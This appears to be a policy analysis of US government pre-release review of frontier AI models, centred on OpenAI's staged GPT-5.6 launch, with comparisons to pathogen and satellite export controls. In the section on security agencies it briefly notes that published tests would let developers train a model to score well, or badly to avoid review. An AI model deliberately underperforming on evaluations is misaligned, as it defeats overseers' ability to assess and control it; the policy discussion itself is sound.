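### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The best evidence of how review works in practice is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6, which happened before the framework existed. OpenAI had planned to launch the model to everyone on 26 June. It had been showing the model to officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it at the White House in early June. Two White House offices then asked the company to limit the launch to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had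 asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

About 20 companies got access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them, and Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reported that customers needed clearance first. The difference is important because telling officials who the customers are is a much lighter duty than asking permission to serve them. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected anything this strict.

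The security worry was again hacking. OpenAI called Sol, the most powerful of the three GPT-5.6 versions, its most capable model yet for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some components of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model did not reach the "critical" level in its safety policy. It also acknowledged that tests cannot cover every way people might combine a model with other tools, and gave this as one reason for a phased release. Some of the delay may therefore have been OpenAI's own choice, although Altman wrote at the time that he had planned an open launch and called the limited preview bad news.

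The Commerce Department's testing centre did the additional testing, and OpenAI stationed technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release. OpenAI released the model publicly the next day, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with officials including the Commerce and Treasury secretaries (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He gave no details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review made the model safer or only delayed its release.

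OpenAI's customers lost less than Anthropic's had, because they could keep using the previous model and did not have to give up any tool already in use. OpenAI still argued that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from businesses and cyber defenders. Altman was more relaxed on the day of the public release. He said that government testing was good if it was "understandable, fair and quick" and that he expected the next round to go more smoothly.

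### Whether this amounts to licensing

A White House official disputed that the government had cleared anything. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. But according to Smillie, OpenAI said it had received the go-ahead from the government's leadership.

No statute stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, and the executive order sets no penalty for developers who decline to take part. Just Security doubts that the president could have created a mandatory scheme without a statute.

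The argument that this arrangement is licensing in practice depends on what OpenAI could expect if it refused. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had driven a rival's newest models off the market. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from a think tank well to the right of the Center for American Progress, called the arrangement a de facto involuntary licensing regime.

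Another possible explanation is that OpenAI wanted to cooperate. On the day Trump signed the order, before Commerce had moved against Anthropic, OpenAI published its own proposals for governing frontier AI, and an executive said it would press for mandatory evaluations. Just Security argues that such partnerships benefit leading developers by giving them the state's legitimacy and keeping competitors out. Tillipman suggests a simpler motive, that agreeing to a voluntary scheme is the best argument against a compulsory one.

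These motives help explain why OpenAI showed officials the model, but they don't explain as well why it accepted a list of 20 customers that it had not expected and publicly disliked. The company described the preview as "the strongest path to broader availability", which suggests that it thought refusing would be slower or riskier. For GPT-5.6, the arrangement seems to have worked much like a licence. It is less clear whether the United States now has a licensing system, because the clear public cases involve two companies in one month, and the framework is secret, so the public can't see how officials have handled models since. An ordinary licensing system would also have public criteria and a way to appeal.

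### Pressure through federal contracts

Tillipman expects the government to use its purchasing power to compel developers to submit models for review before release. Large developers already sell to federal agencies and want to sell more, so officials would not need licensing powers if they could make the review a condition of doing business with the government.

Congress could write such a condition into procurement law. It did something similar with section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors found it cheaper to make every product accessible than to maintain a separate government version, so the purchasing rule changed the commercial market. The White House could also act alone. FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, began as guidance and quickly became a practical requirement for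 selling to agencies, and Congress put it into law only later. Even a single agency could give extra credit to bids that use a reviewed model. Tillipman thinks this kind of scoring advantage is often more powerful at first than a formal requirement, since companies adapt to it before anyone announces a mandate.

Conditions in government contracts can reach developers who never sign one. A firm that sells software to the government that is built on another company's model has to certify that it meets the contract's terms, and it may be liable if the certification is false. It therefore passes the terms on to the developer. The Energy Department already uses a clause on the administration's rules against ideological bias in AI, and the clause applies to subcontractors at every tier.

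Tillipman wrote in June, before the framework was complete, and gives no example of an agency that had made the review a condition of a contract. Suppliers can also resist such conditions. In one of her precedents, defence contractors narrowed the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification and delayed it for years. But given this administration's dispute with Anthropic over contract terms, it would be surprising if it did not use contracts to press for review. Procurement pressure would also do less direct harm to commerce than an export order, because a developer could refuse the review and still sell to private customers that did not themselves sell to the government.

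### The case for security agencies

Even some critics of the secrecy think security agencies should have a large role. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) concedes that review before release is reasonable, because governments have for decades reviewed dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses.

Whether a model is dangerous depends partly on what attackers can already do without it, and an intelligence agency knows more about that than a civilian tester does. If the NSA knows that a foreign service has broken into a power company's office network but cannot work out how to reach the control systems, the NSA can test whether a new model supplies the missing step. A civilian office without that intelligence could only measure hacking ability in general. The agencies that buy AI are even less able to test models. Tillipman notes that they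 usually lack both the expertise and the test environments to assess a frontier model.

Officials also have good reasons to keep the tests secret. If they published their prompts and scoring rules, developers could train a model to do well on those questions, or badly if a low score meant avoiding review. Tillipman wants much more openness than the government has allowed, but she accepts that a published benchmark would soon be worthless.

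The government also moved quickly. Trump signed the order within about two months of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, and officials finished the framework 60 days later. A statute would almost certainly have taken longer, and models' hacking abilities were improving.

The most practical argument is that giving software engineers a head start over attackers could prevent real harm. A model that finds flaws in software will find the same flaws for both groups. If both get it on the same day, attackers have the advantage because they need only one usable flaw, while the engineers have to find as many as they can, write fixes and persuade everyone to install them. The order supports a head start with a Treasury-led clearinghouse, which IAPS, a research group, describes as a hub for coordinating the search for flaws, confirming them and distributing patches.

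The value of the head start depends on who gets it. Only the government has the model for the first 30 days, so private defenders gain nothing then unless officials search for flaws on their behalf. After that, the trusted partners benefit. Much of the world's most widely used software depends on small teams and volunteers, who are unlikely to be on a list of 20 companies. These and other excluded defenders lose more as the restricted stage gets longer, as OpenAI complained.

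These arguments are good reasons for security agencies to help with testing, but weaker reasons for the NSA director to have the power to decide which models count as covered. Tillipman proposes that Commerce's civilian testers publish a common standard and that the NSA add the classified threat information in a confidential annex. Her proposal looks workable because the civilian centre did the additional testing of GPT-5.6, apparently to the administration's satisfaction.

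### Unknown requirements

The Foundation for American Innovation complained in June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model approved. Officials have presumably had an answer since August, but most developers and customers still do not, so a company choosing a release date or a hospital choosing a supplier has to guess.

De Mooy has a good reply to the argument for secrecy, which is that export-control rules have for decades published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer, while the government kept its methods of assessment classified. Officials could likewise state what kinds of hacking ability trigger a review of an AI model and keep the tests themselves secret. She would also set a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific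 legal power and gave its reasons. None of this would help an attacker much. Under the present order, a developer who thinks the NSA has made a mistake has no enforceable right to an explanation or an appeal.

Another weakness is that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes outside assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. It acknowledges that this would take extra time and resources. The centres would be less independent of the government than of the companies, since they work under contract to the Pentagon.

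### Incumbents, partners and political favours

The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) praises the order for rejecting mandatory licensing, but warns that review could become a bottleneck that only the best-funded companies can get through. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI could keep technical staff in Washington and send its chief executive to talk to cabinet secretaries, which a start-up with 40 employees could not do. For now, few firms of that size build models near the frontier, so most of the burden falls on the incumbents. Developers of open-weight models have more reason to worry, because the order contains no advice on how to stage a release that they cannot take back.

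The choice of trusted partners may distort competition more, because it affects companies that merely use AI. A bank on the list could have the best available model weeks before its rivals. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* noted that the list for GPT-5.6 was not public and nobody could apply to join it. De Mooy reports that roughly 100 organisations had approved access to restricted models by early August, and calls the practice industrial policy without accountability. Giving defenders a head start unavoidably involves some favouritism. Published criteria, such as responsibility for a power grid or widely used software, would at least tie early access to its purpose.

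The same discretion gives officials political leverage. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and excludes the Democratic National Committee. The International Center for Law & Economics, which supports the order much more, worries that a future government could use the review to pressure developers over lawful content. Nobody has shown that either has happened, but Judge Lin's ruling on the Pentagon dispute gives some basis for these fears, and a secret process would make such abuse hard to detect.

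### What a 30-day delay costs

The cost of waiting depends on how fast the rest of the field is moving. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that it completes half the time. Since 3.6 months is about 110 days, the frontier grows over a delay of *d* days by a factor of

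2^(*d*/110).

With a doubling time of 110 days, growth over 30 days is 2^(30/110) ≈ 1.21, or about 21 percent. METR found that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on its newer tasks. By the time a model that matched them finished a 30-day review, the frontier would be at about 33 hours.

A delay also shortens a developer's lead over free alternatives. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), estimated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. A 30-day delay would take away about a third of that lead.

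| Delay | Growth of the frontier | Share of a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days (GPT-5.6's limited preview) | 9% | 14% |
| 30 days (the most the order allows for government access) | 21% | 33% |
| 90 days (the period in the earlier draft) | 76% | 99% |

The figures for 30 and 90 days rest mainly on the assumption that the developer would otherwise have released the model on the day the review began. This is probably too pessimistic, because a review can overlap with other release work. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for a month before the preview, and it also spent several weeks attacking and strengthening its own safeguards. If 20 days of a 30-day review overlap with such work, the real delay is 10 days, and the frontier moves by about 6.5 percent. However, any time during which only the trusted partners have the model adds to the delay.

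The lead would also shrink only once. If every American model came out 30 days late, the gap would fall from three months to two and stay there, provided both sides kept improving at the same speed. The gap might shrink by less if Chinese developers train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, because later releases would delay them too. Raschka's estimate may already include some of the loss, if any of the closed models he compared had gone through review. A 21 percent longer time horizon does not make a product 21 percent more valuable. METR's tasks are largely about software, and a customer who uses a model to summarise documents might not notice the difference.

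For developers, the larger worry is revenue. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official quoted by Willison (2026), argues that laboratories have only a few months to earn back the cost of a model before competitors catch up and margins fall, so every week of delay hurts. This argument is most convincing when competitors do not have to wait. If all American developers face the same review, each one's period of high earnings starts and ends later. But if officials delay one company for two weeks and not its rival, the first company permanently loses two weeks of high earnings. Uneven treatment could therefore cost a developer more than a slow review that applied to everyone, and no developer can check whether its rivals are treated the same while the framework stays secret.

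## American rules on dangerous pathogens and their effect on research

American rules on dangerous pathogens have been in force for more than twenty years, long enough for researchers to compare work on the organisms they control with work on one they don't. Pathogen research, like AI, can be used to protect people or to harm them. Learning how anthrax kills may help scientists make a vaccine or a weapon, and a model that finds software flaws can help defenders or attackers.

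### What the rules require

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with training in microbiology and ties to a white supremacist group, used a falsified letterhead to obtain three vials of plague bacteria from a microbe supplier. No law stopped him from owning them, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) describes how Congress responded in 1996 by ordering a list of pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health, now known as select agents. Laboratories had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) if they sent or received a select agent, but a laboratory that had kept anthrax for years did not have to tell anyone. In autumn 2001 someone sent anthrax spores through the American mail, and five people died. The FBI asked for a list of every laboratory that held the bacterium, but the CDC's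 list was probably incomplete.

Congress then passed two much stricter laws. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to possess a biological agent of a type or quantity not justified by research or another peaceful purpose. It also barred "restricted persons" from select agents, including convicted felons, fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people dishonourably discharged from the armed forces, and nationals of countries that the State Department considers sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents of the United States.

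The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of June 2002 extended registration to everyone who possesses or uses a select agent. A laboratory must limit access to people with a legitimate need and submit their names and fingerprints for a federal background check. Government inspectors can visit to check compliance.

These limits on who may work with dangerous pathogens are narrower than the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, which required a licence for every foreigner in the world. A Canadian microbiologist who passes the check can work with Ebola in Maryland, although deemed-export rules may also apply to her.

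When the CDC published the detailed rules in December 2002, officials expected them to affect more than 1,500 institutions and to cost each one between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year (Brickley, *Sweeping controls on select agents*). Ten years later, Morse counted just over 400 registered facilities. Some institutions may have destroyed their stocks to avoid the expense, but officials may also have overestimated how many had stocks.

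### Papers per million dollars

Beatrice Dias, Leonardo Reyes-Gonzalez, Francisco Veloso and Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University published the best-known study of the rules' effects in 2010. They counted the scientific papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus from before and after 2002, as well as the authors and the institutions that worked together. They also divided the number of papers by American research funding. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that can cause pneumonia but is not a select agent, as a control.

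CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) reports the funding results in the first two columns of figures below. The other two columns are calculated from these by division.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper multiplied by | After dividing by the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

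Casman estimated that the price of research had risen perhaps fivefold for anthrax and twofold for Ebola, as Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, reported. Those are roughly the raw increases. But a paper on *Klebsiella* also cost about 1.5 times as much after 2002, and the select agent rules did not apply to it. Research was evidently becoming more expensive for other reasons, so a fairer estimate divides each raw increase by the control's:

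anthrax: (17/3) ÷ (26/17) ≈ 3.7

Ebola: (14/6) ÷ (26/17) ≈ 1.5

The adjustment removes more than a third of both increases. The anthrax figure is still large, but the Ebola figure is weak evidence because its direction depends on whether the comparison uses division or subtraction. With subtraction, anthrax research lost 14 papers per million dollars, 5 more than the control, *Klebsiella*. Ebola research lost only 8, so it appears to have done slightly better than the control, which lost 9. Division is the more sensible method here, because the three fields started at different levels and a general rise in salaries or equipment prices would affect them roughly in proportion. The figures are also whole numbers, and rounding alone would allow an adjusted increase of about 2.9 to 4.8 times for anthrax and 1.3 to 1.8 times for Ebola.

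### What did not decline

By most other measures, both fields grew. Dias and colleagues found that after 2002 they produced more papers per year, had more authors and attracted new ones faster. More institutions took part, and they collaborated more. Critics had predicted that a few well-guarded institutions would become gatekeepers and that American scientists would leave the field in large numbers. According to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010), neither happened, and the US Army became much more collaborative.

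Work with foreign scientists is the main exception. Casman said the rules had inhibited it, but the study's own results are more mixed. Foreign co-authorship fell for part of the anthrax research and grew for Ebola. Dias and colleagues also found that authors entered and left the two controlled fields faster, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*.

Federal biodefence funding rose enormously after the anthrax letters, so the growth in papers does not show that the rules were harmless. A field with several times as much money can publish more papers even if each one costs far more. Anyone who counted only papers would have missed the problem. The same could happen with AI if a government restricted powerful models and also paid for more research on defending against them.

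### Whether the rules caused the extra cost

The funding surge is also the main reason to doubt the adjusted figures, because grants are awarded before the papers they fund appear. If a government doubles its grants this year and the papers take three years to appear, papers per dollar will fall by half in the meantime, with or without new rules. Dias and colleagues acknowledged that they could not match particular grants to particular papers. Their control, research on *Klebsiella*, corrects for changes that affected microbiology as a whole, but it had no comparable funding surge, so it cannot separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the extra money.

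The money also paid for work on vaccines and drugs, which the government wanted after 2001. Getting one approved takes many experiments but produces few papers. Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*, explain that studies for a product licence need more staff and far more documentation than basic research, and often compete with it for rooms in the highest-security laboratories. A laboratory that spent two years testing an Ebola vaccine in monkeys might therefore look very inefficient by Dias and colleagues' measure.

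Another problem is that the same policy may have affected research on the control organism, *Klebsiella*. Miller reported in *Biodefense spending by the numbers* that 758 microbiologists signed an open letter in early 2005 complaining that biodefence had taken money from other research on bacteria. The federal institute that funded much of this work disputed the claim. If the signatories were right, it is hard to tell in which direction this would bias the comparison. Losing grants might make the control look more efficient for a while, as scientists published the results of earlier funding, but losing its best scientists would make it look less efficient. The letter is also the clearest claim of crowding out in this case, although the signatories said that security work had displaced other science, not commerce.

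Interviews with scientists make it more likely that the rules caused at least part of the increase. Grant reports that some told Casman their work took twice as long because of the paperwork, and that research money was going to guards, cameras and walls. They had to record precise volumes even when moving drops of bacteria between containers in the same laboratory. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, waited about a month for access to the highest-security laboratory in 1998. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months to enter the laboratory one level below, where they trained. However, Hensley pointed out that the Army had added its own requirements, so the two laws did not cause the whole delay.

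The rules likely made anthrax research considerably more expensive, though probably by less than a factor of 3.7. The study does not establish much of an effect on Ebola research in either direction.

### Projects that never started

Counting papers per dollar misses the research that nobody attempted. People catch valley fever by inhaling *Coccidioides*, a fungus that lives in the desert soil of the American Southwest, and about 50,000 people a year get the disease. Wilkie's *Select-Agent Security Clearance Stymies Research* describes how the clearance rules halted work on the fungus by John Galgiani, who directed a valley fever centre in Tucson and wanted to find out why the disease had become an epidemic in southern Arizona. The restriction lasted until officials took the fungus off the select-agent list.

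In *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues looked for this kind of loss after officials updated the rules in 2012 and 2017. They interviewed researchers, safety officers, public health laboratories and companies. Many institutions had reduced the number of people in their select agent programmes or hosted fewer visiting scientists, because each person needed vetting. Some had stopped working on select agents. Scientists whose projects were delayed sometimes switched to organisms outside the rules, and others might take their skills abroad.

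Berger and colleagues say that their cases are illustrative and that they cannot tell how common each problem is. They interviewed a limited number of people, all of them affected by the rules and so unlikely to underestimate the burden. But the interviews show how the losses happen. Research can stop even when a university keeps its permit, if its managers decide that a single anthrax laboratory isn't worth the price of guards and a full-time compliance officer. Compliance costs that come out of a research grant also leave less money for the research itself. Dedicated government funding for compliance would at least avoid that.

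### The stricter tier

By 2008 the list had grown to 79 agents, and the same security rules applied to organisms that posed very different risks. A federal advisory board suggested shortening the list or dividing it into tiers, according to The Scientist's *Biosecurity rules under review*. The article also reports that scientists had to prove a weakened strain was not dangerous to get it exempted, but needed select agent clearance to gather the evidence.

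President Obama ordered a reform of the rules in 2010, and officials completed it in 2012. They cut the list of regulated agents to 66 and put 13 of them in a new Tier 1, for those with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse and for mass casualties or other devastating effects (Wells, Grisham and Parker, 2025, *Trimming tiers*). Laboratories that hold a Tier 1 agent must assess each person's suitability before granting access, restrict entry outside working hours, install intrusion detection and additional barriers, and train staff every year to recognise threats from colleagues.

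The emphasis on colleagues arose from the case of Bruce Ivins, who had worked for about 30 years at the Army's laboratory for infectious diseases. In 2008 the FBI identified him as the sender of the anthrax letters. If the FBI was right, the rules of 2001 and 2002 had focused on the wrong people, because Ivins already had legitimate access.

Tiering reduced the burden for laboratories whose organisms left the list. Laboratories working with lower-tier agents mainly benefited by avoiding the new security measures, but they still had to register and vet their staff. The burden grew for work on the most dangerous agents, which were placed in Tier 1. These included anthrax and Ebola, the two fields in which Dias and colleagues had measured rising costs. Four years later, the National Academies' *Research with Select Agents and Toxins* (2016) still described the regulations as burdensome. Nobody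 seems to have repeated the papers-per-dollar comparison for the two tiers, so the amount of research the reform saved is unknown.

Officials have also added agents to Tier 1 but never moved one down. They added a relative of anthrax in 2017 and the Nipah virus in 2024. Wells and colleagues blame the lack of published criteria for moving agents down. They point out that plague is still in Tier 1 even though sanitation and medicines are now very effective against it. Agents are sometimes removed from the list entirely, as the valley fever fungus was, but without a published standard a laboratory cannot know what evidence would lead to removal. Wells and colleagues suggest copying the endangered species list, which uses the same clear criteria for adding and removing species.

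Ranking hazards is harder than it sounds. Pillai, Fruetel and colleagues (2022), in *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*, scored 73 pathogens from 0 to 10 on each of 15 criteria, such as the death rate, the ease of production and the availability of treatment. A pathogen's total is the sum of each score multiplied by the weight of that criterion:

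*A* = *a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + … + *a*₁₅*w*₁₅

They also plotted the difficulty of an attack against its consequences, and the results mostly agreed with the official list. But wherever they drew the line, some pathogens fell very close to it. They left the burden of regulation out of the scores, so an official using this method would treat two equally dangerous organisms the same way, even if one infected thousands of Americans a year and many laboratories needed to study it, while the other had no natural cases.

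Other critics think the lists are too narrow. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, calls American pathogen research outside these rules a "Wild West". He praises the requirement that laboratories submit certain experiments on select agents for review, but complains that it covers only two categories. Wells and colleagues note that no mechanism exists for measuring whether the rules reduce the risk, so there is little evidence of their effect on safety.

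### Samples and software

Sorting AI models by hazard level would raise the same questions about where to draw the line and how a model could move to a lower level. The pathogen rules suggest that the process for lowering a level needs as much attention as the process for raising it. This is particularly true for AI, because a model that is exceptional at hacking this year may be ordinary the next.

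The closest AI equivalent of a select agent laboratory is a company that keeps its model's weights on its own servers. Officials could register the company, inspect its security and vet the fairly small number of employees who can copy the weights. These checks would be far narrower than the June 2026 order and ordinary customers would not notice them, but they would not deal with a customer who uses the model to plan an attack.

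Vetting would probably hurt AI research more than it hurt microbiology, because AI moves faster. Shurtleff and colleagues report that federal background investigations take 3 to 24 months. METR found that the length of task the best models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would roughly triple while a new engineer waited six months for clearance. Companies could reduce the harm by letting recruits start on work that needs no clearance.

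The comparison with pathogens no longer holds once a model's weights leave the company. A thief needs a laboratory and some skill to grow more bacteria from a stolen sample, and inspectors can find and destroy each new physical stock. Anyone with the weights file can copy a model perfectly in minutes and send it abroad. A rule requiring holders of an open-weight model to register would have to cover everyone who had ever downloaded it, and would still not reach copies in other countries.

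Biology is starting to have a similar problem, because companies can now manufacture DNA from a digital sequence. An inventory of stored samples does not stop someone who has the sequence and can order the DNA in pieces. The select agent list covers synthetic genetic material that can produce a listed virus, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026) identifies shorter dangerous sequences as a gap.

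An open-weight model already in circulation is more like valley fever than anthrax. If American researchers needed a clearance to study such a model, they would lose months of work on its weaknesses, while attackers elsewhere could keep using their own copies.

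## Arms export controls on commercial satellites

Unlike the laboratories covered by the pathogen rules, which rarely sell anything, satellite makers had foreign customers to lose. From 1999 to 2014, American satellite makers had to export under the same rules as makers of fighter jets. Industry groups and many officials cited their experience as proof that security controls drive business abroad. The controls did reduce the companies' sales, but probably by far less than the most quoted figures.

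### From a failed launch to the munitions list

In February 1996 a new Chinese rocket crashed just after lift-off and destroyed the American-built satellite it was carrying. Insurers wanted an explanation before covering another launch, so the Chinese launch company asked Western engineers, including some from the American manufacturers Loral and Hughes, to review its findings. No American official took part. The engineers doubted the Chinese diagnosis, pointed out two other possible causes and recommended more tests. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), a study of the American space industry, reports that the Pentagon concluded this advice had very likely led China to the real fault, and that the companies had seriously violated export controls by giving it.

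The Pentagon cared because much of what makes a rocket reliable also makes a missile reliable. Hughes had helped China investigate another launch failure in 1995. The House Select Committee's *Satellite Launches in the PRC* found that the lessons from that investigation applied directly to the rockets that launch Chinese military satellites. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology of the affair, records that Loral later settled for $20 million, and Hughes and Boeing for $32 million.

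In 1996, the government moved commercial communications satellites from the State Department's arms controls to the Commerce Department's lighter ones. Congress reversed this in 1998, and from March 1999 all commercial satellites and their parts were back on the munitions list.

This did not fit the offence well. Marion Blakey, who led the Aerospace Industries Association, an industry lobby, pointed out in Breaking Defense that China had received data about rocket failures, not satellite technology. Commerce's lighter rules also do not fully explain the leak. According to the House Select Committee, Hughes had already exceeded the terms of a State Department licence in 1993, although the company said officials had approved what it disclosed.

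### What arms licensing required

The State Department controls weapons under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), while the Commerce Department controls goods with both civilian and military uses. Suppose a French company wanted an American antenna for a communications satellite. Under ITAR, the supplier needed an approved agreement before its engineers could discuss technical details with the French company's engineers. The French company had to disclose any employees from third countries who would see the data. If the parties later added a component or raised the price, they had to apply for an amendment to the agreement. The Space Foundation's *ITAR and the U.S. Space Industry* adds that Congress also had to review most sales of whole communications satellites, because these often cost several hundred million dollars.

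Because the satellite contained the American antenna, the French company needed the US government's permission to sell the satellite to a customer in Brazil, however little the antenna was worth. Under the Commerce Department's rules, the company would normally have needed no permission if controlled American parts made up less than 25 percent of the satellite's value.

Pentagon staff also had to monitor launches outside NATO and a few other allied countries, at the manufacturer's expense. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) describes how poorly this requirement matched the risk. In Russia, the law made American companies guard a specially built table after the satellite had left it, but required no monitoring when American and Russian engineers discussed modifying a Russian engine for an American rocket.

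Congress had put satellites on the munitions list by statute, so no president could remove them, even after other countries had learned to make equivalent parts. The rules for the most tightly controlled pathogens have a similar but less rigid problem, because officials have never published a standard for moving an agent to a lower tier.

### The evidence of lost business

The most quoted figures, from a study by the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Commerce Department, show that the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 percent in 1996–1998 to 41 percent in 2002–2005.

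European companies began to advertise satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning that they contained no American parts subject to arms export controls. The French company Alcatel Space adopted this policy in 2002 and launched its first such satellite on a Chinese rocket in 2005, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* (2009). Buyers could save money by avoiding American suppliers, because American law barred satellites with American parts from Chinese launches, which could cost up to 40 percent less than Western ones.

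The 2007 study also surveyed 202 companies and business units, which attributed $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales to ITAR licensing between 2003 and 2006. Officials had refused only about 1 percent of applications, so the losses came mostly from delays. The average time to approve a technical agreement rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006, and a telecommunications company choosing a supplier might not wait that long. Compliance cost the smallest suppliers almost 8 percent of their foreign sales, compared with about 1 percent for the largest contractors.

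Some companies gave up sales they could probably have made legally. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), a much larger survey with 3,780 responses, one company described turning away a Canadian customer who wanted magnets for satellites. The customer said the magnets weren't controlled, but the company found the rules too hard to interpret and decided not to risk it. Respondents estimated that they lost between $988 million and $2 billion in sales from 2009 to 2012.

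Export controls also hurt research. Among organisations that used the export system, 28 percent of universities had changed their research spending because of the controls, compared with 9 percent of companies. Those universities, only about 13 in number, explained that they had avoided projects with foreign universities, or projects on which foreign students and staff could not work. One large manufacturer reported in the 2007 survey that it had stopped hiring foreign nationals.

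Blakey made the broadest claim, that the rules had turned the industry into "a de facto arsenal sustained almost exclusively by U.S. military purchases". This would be a serious case of crowding out, but the Air Force Research Laboratory's figures do not support it. Domestic defence customers accounted for about 35 percent of the surveyed companies' space sales in 2006, and for more than half among makers of major components. The overall share had fallen from about 39 percent in 2003, because domestic civilian sales grew by 63 percent and defence sales by only 29 percent. The figures do not cover the years just after the rules changed, when exports might have fallen.

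### Hoffner's rebuttal

In *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (2020), John Hoffner argues that the rules did much less damage than the industry and its supporters claimed. His most striking evidence is that the American share recovered while satellites were still under ITAR. By 2009 it was returning to its earlier level, and in 2013 it reached a record 69 percent. Studies that blamed the rules usually stopped at 2008 or earlier, and so missed the recovery.

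He also objects to the dates used in the usual comparison of the industry before and after ITAR. Manufacturers record revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the customer places the order. The 63 percent share in the late 1990s therefore included many satellites that customers had ordered in the early 1990s, when arms controls also applied, so much of the "before" period reflects sales made under ITAR.

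The fall in market share also coincided with the collapse of the telecommunications boom. Iridium and Globalstar, two American operators of large satellite fleets, went bankrupt, and a third company, Teledesic, cancelled its planned fleet. Hoffner adds that Europe and China had their own reasons to build up space industries, including security and jobs. China, for example, launched the first test satellite for its own navigation system in 2000.

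Finally, he questions whether the European alternative really existed. The State Department discovered that the most profitable "ITAR-free" satellite, the Spacebus 4000, had always contained American parts. Some American suppliers had failed to get licences, and the government later fined them. The manufacturer, Thales Alenia Space, had abandoned its ITAR-free line by 2013, a year before the United States relaxed its rules.

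### How much of the damage was real

The table below illustrates Hoffner's point about dates with a rough calculation that assumes customers ordered each satellite three years before its launch. The last column covers only commercial communications satellites in geostationary orbit, where they stay above one point on the equator. It is based on the number of satellites launched, and its first figure covers 1994–1998.

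| Launched | Probably ordered | Rules at the time of the order | American share of all satellite revenue | American share of geostationary satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–1998 | 1993–1995 | Mostly arms rules | 63% | 72% |
| 1999–2001 | 1996–1998 | Mostly Commerce rules | 52% | 66% |
| 2002–2006 | 1999–2003 | Arms rules | 42% | 62% |

About half of the fall in revenue share, 11 of the 21 percentage points, seems to have occurred among satellites ordered under the lighter rules. The three-year gap is approximate, and the return to ITAR in 1999 may have disrupted some contracts already under way. Even so, the arms rules are hard to blame for a decline that apparently began before most of the affected orders.

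The geostationary figures are probably the better guide to competitiveness because they leave out the large low-orbit fleets, which American companies mostly built and which collapsed when the telecommunications boom ended. When the Air Force Research Laboratory counted all commercial communications satellites, the American share of launches fell by 19 percentage points between the first period and the last. Without the low-orbit fleets it fell by 10, and only 4 of those points came after the transition period. Four points is a more plausible starting point than 22 for estimating the rules' effect, but it is not an upper limit, because the rules may also have delayed a recovery.

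Hoffner's best figure, the 69 percent share in 2013, may include satellites built for governments. The revenue data that the Air Force Research Laboratory used include them, and Hoffner took his figures from the same industry association. If the later data include them too, a few expensive American military satellites could have raised the share without any foreign customers returning. The recovery shows that the industry survived under ITAR, but it is weak evidence of how many foreign sales the industry missed.

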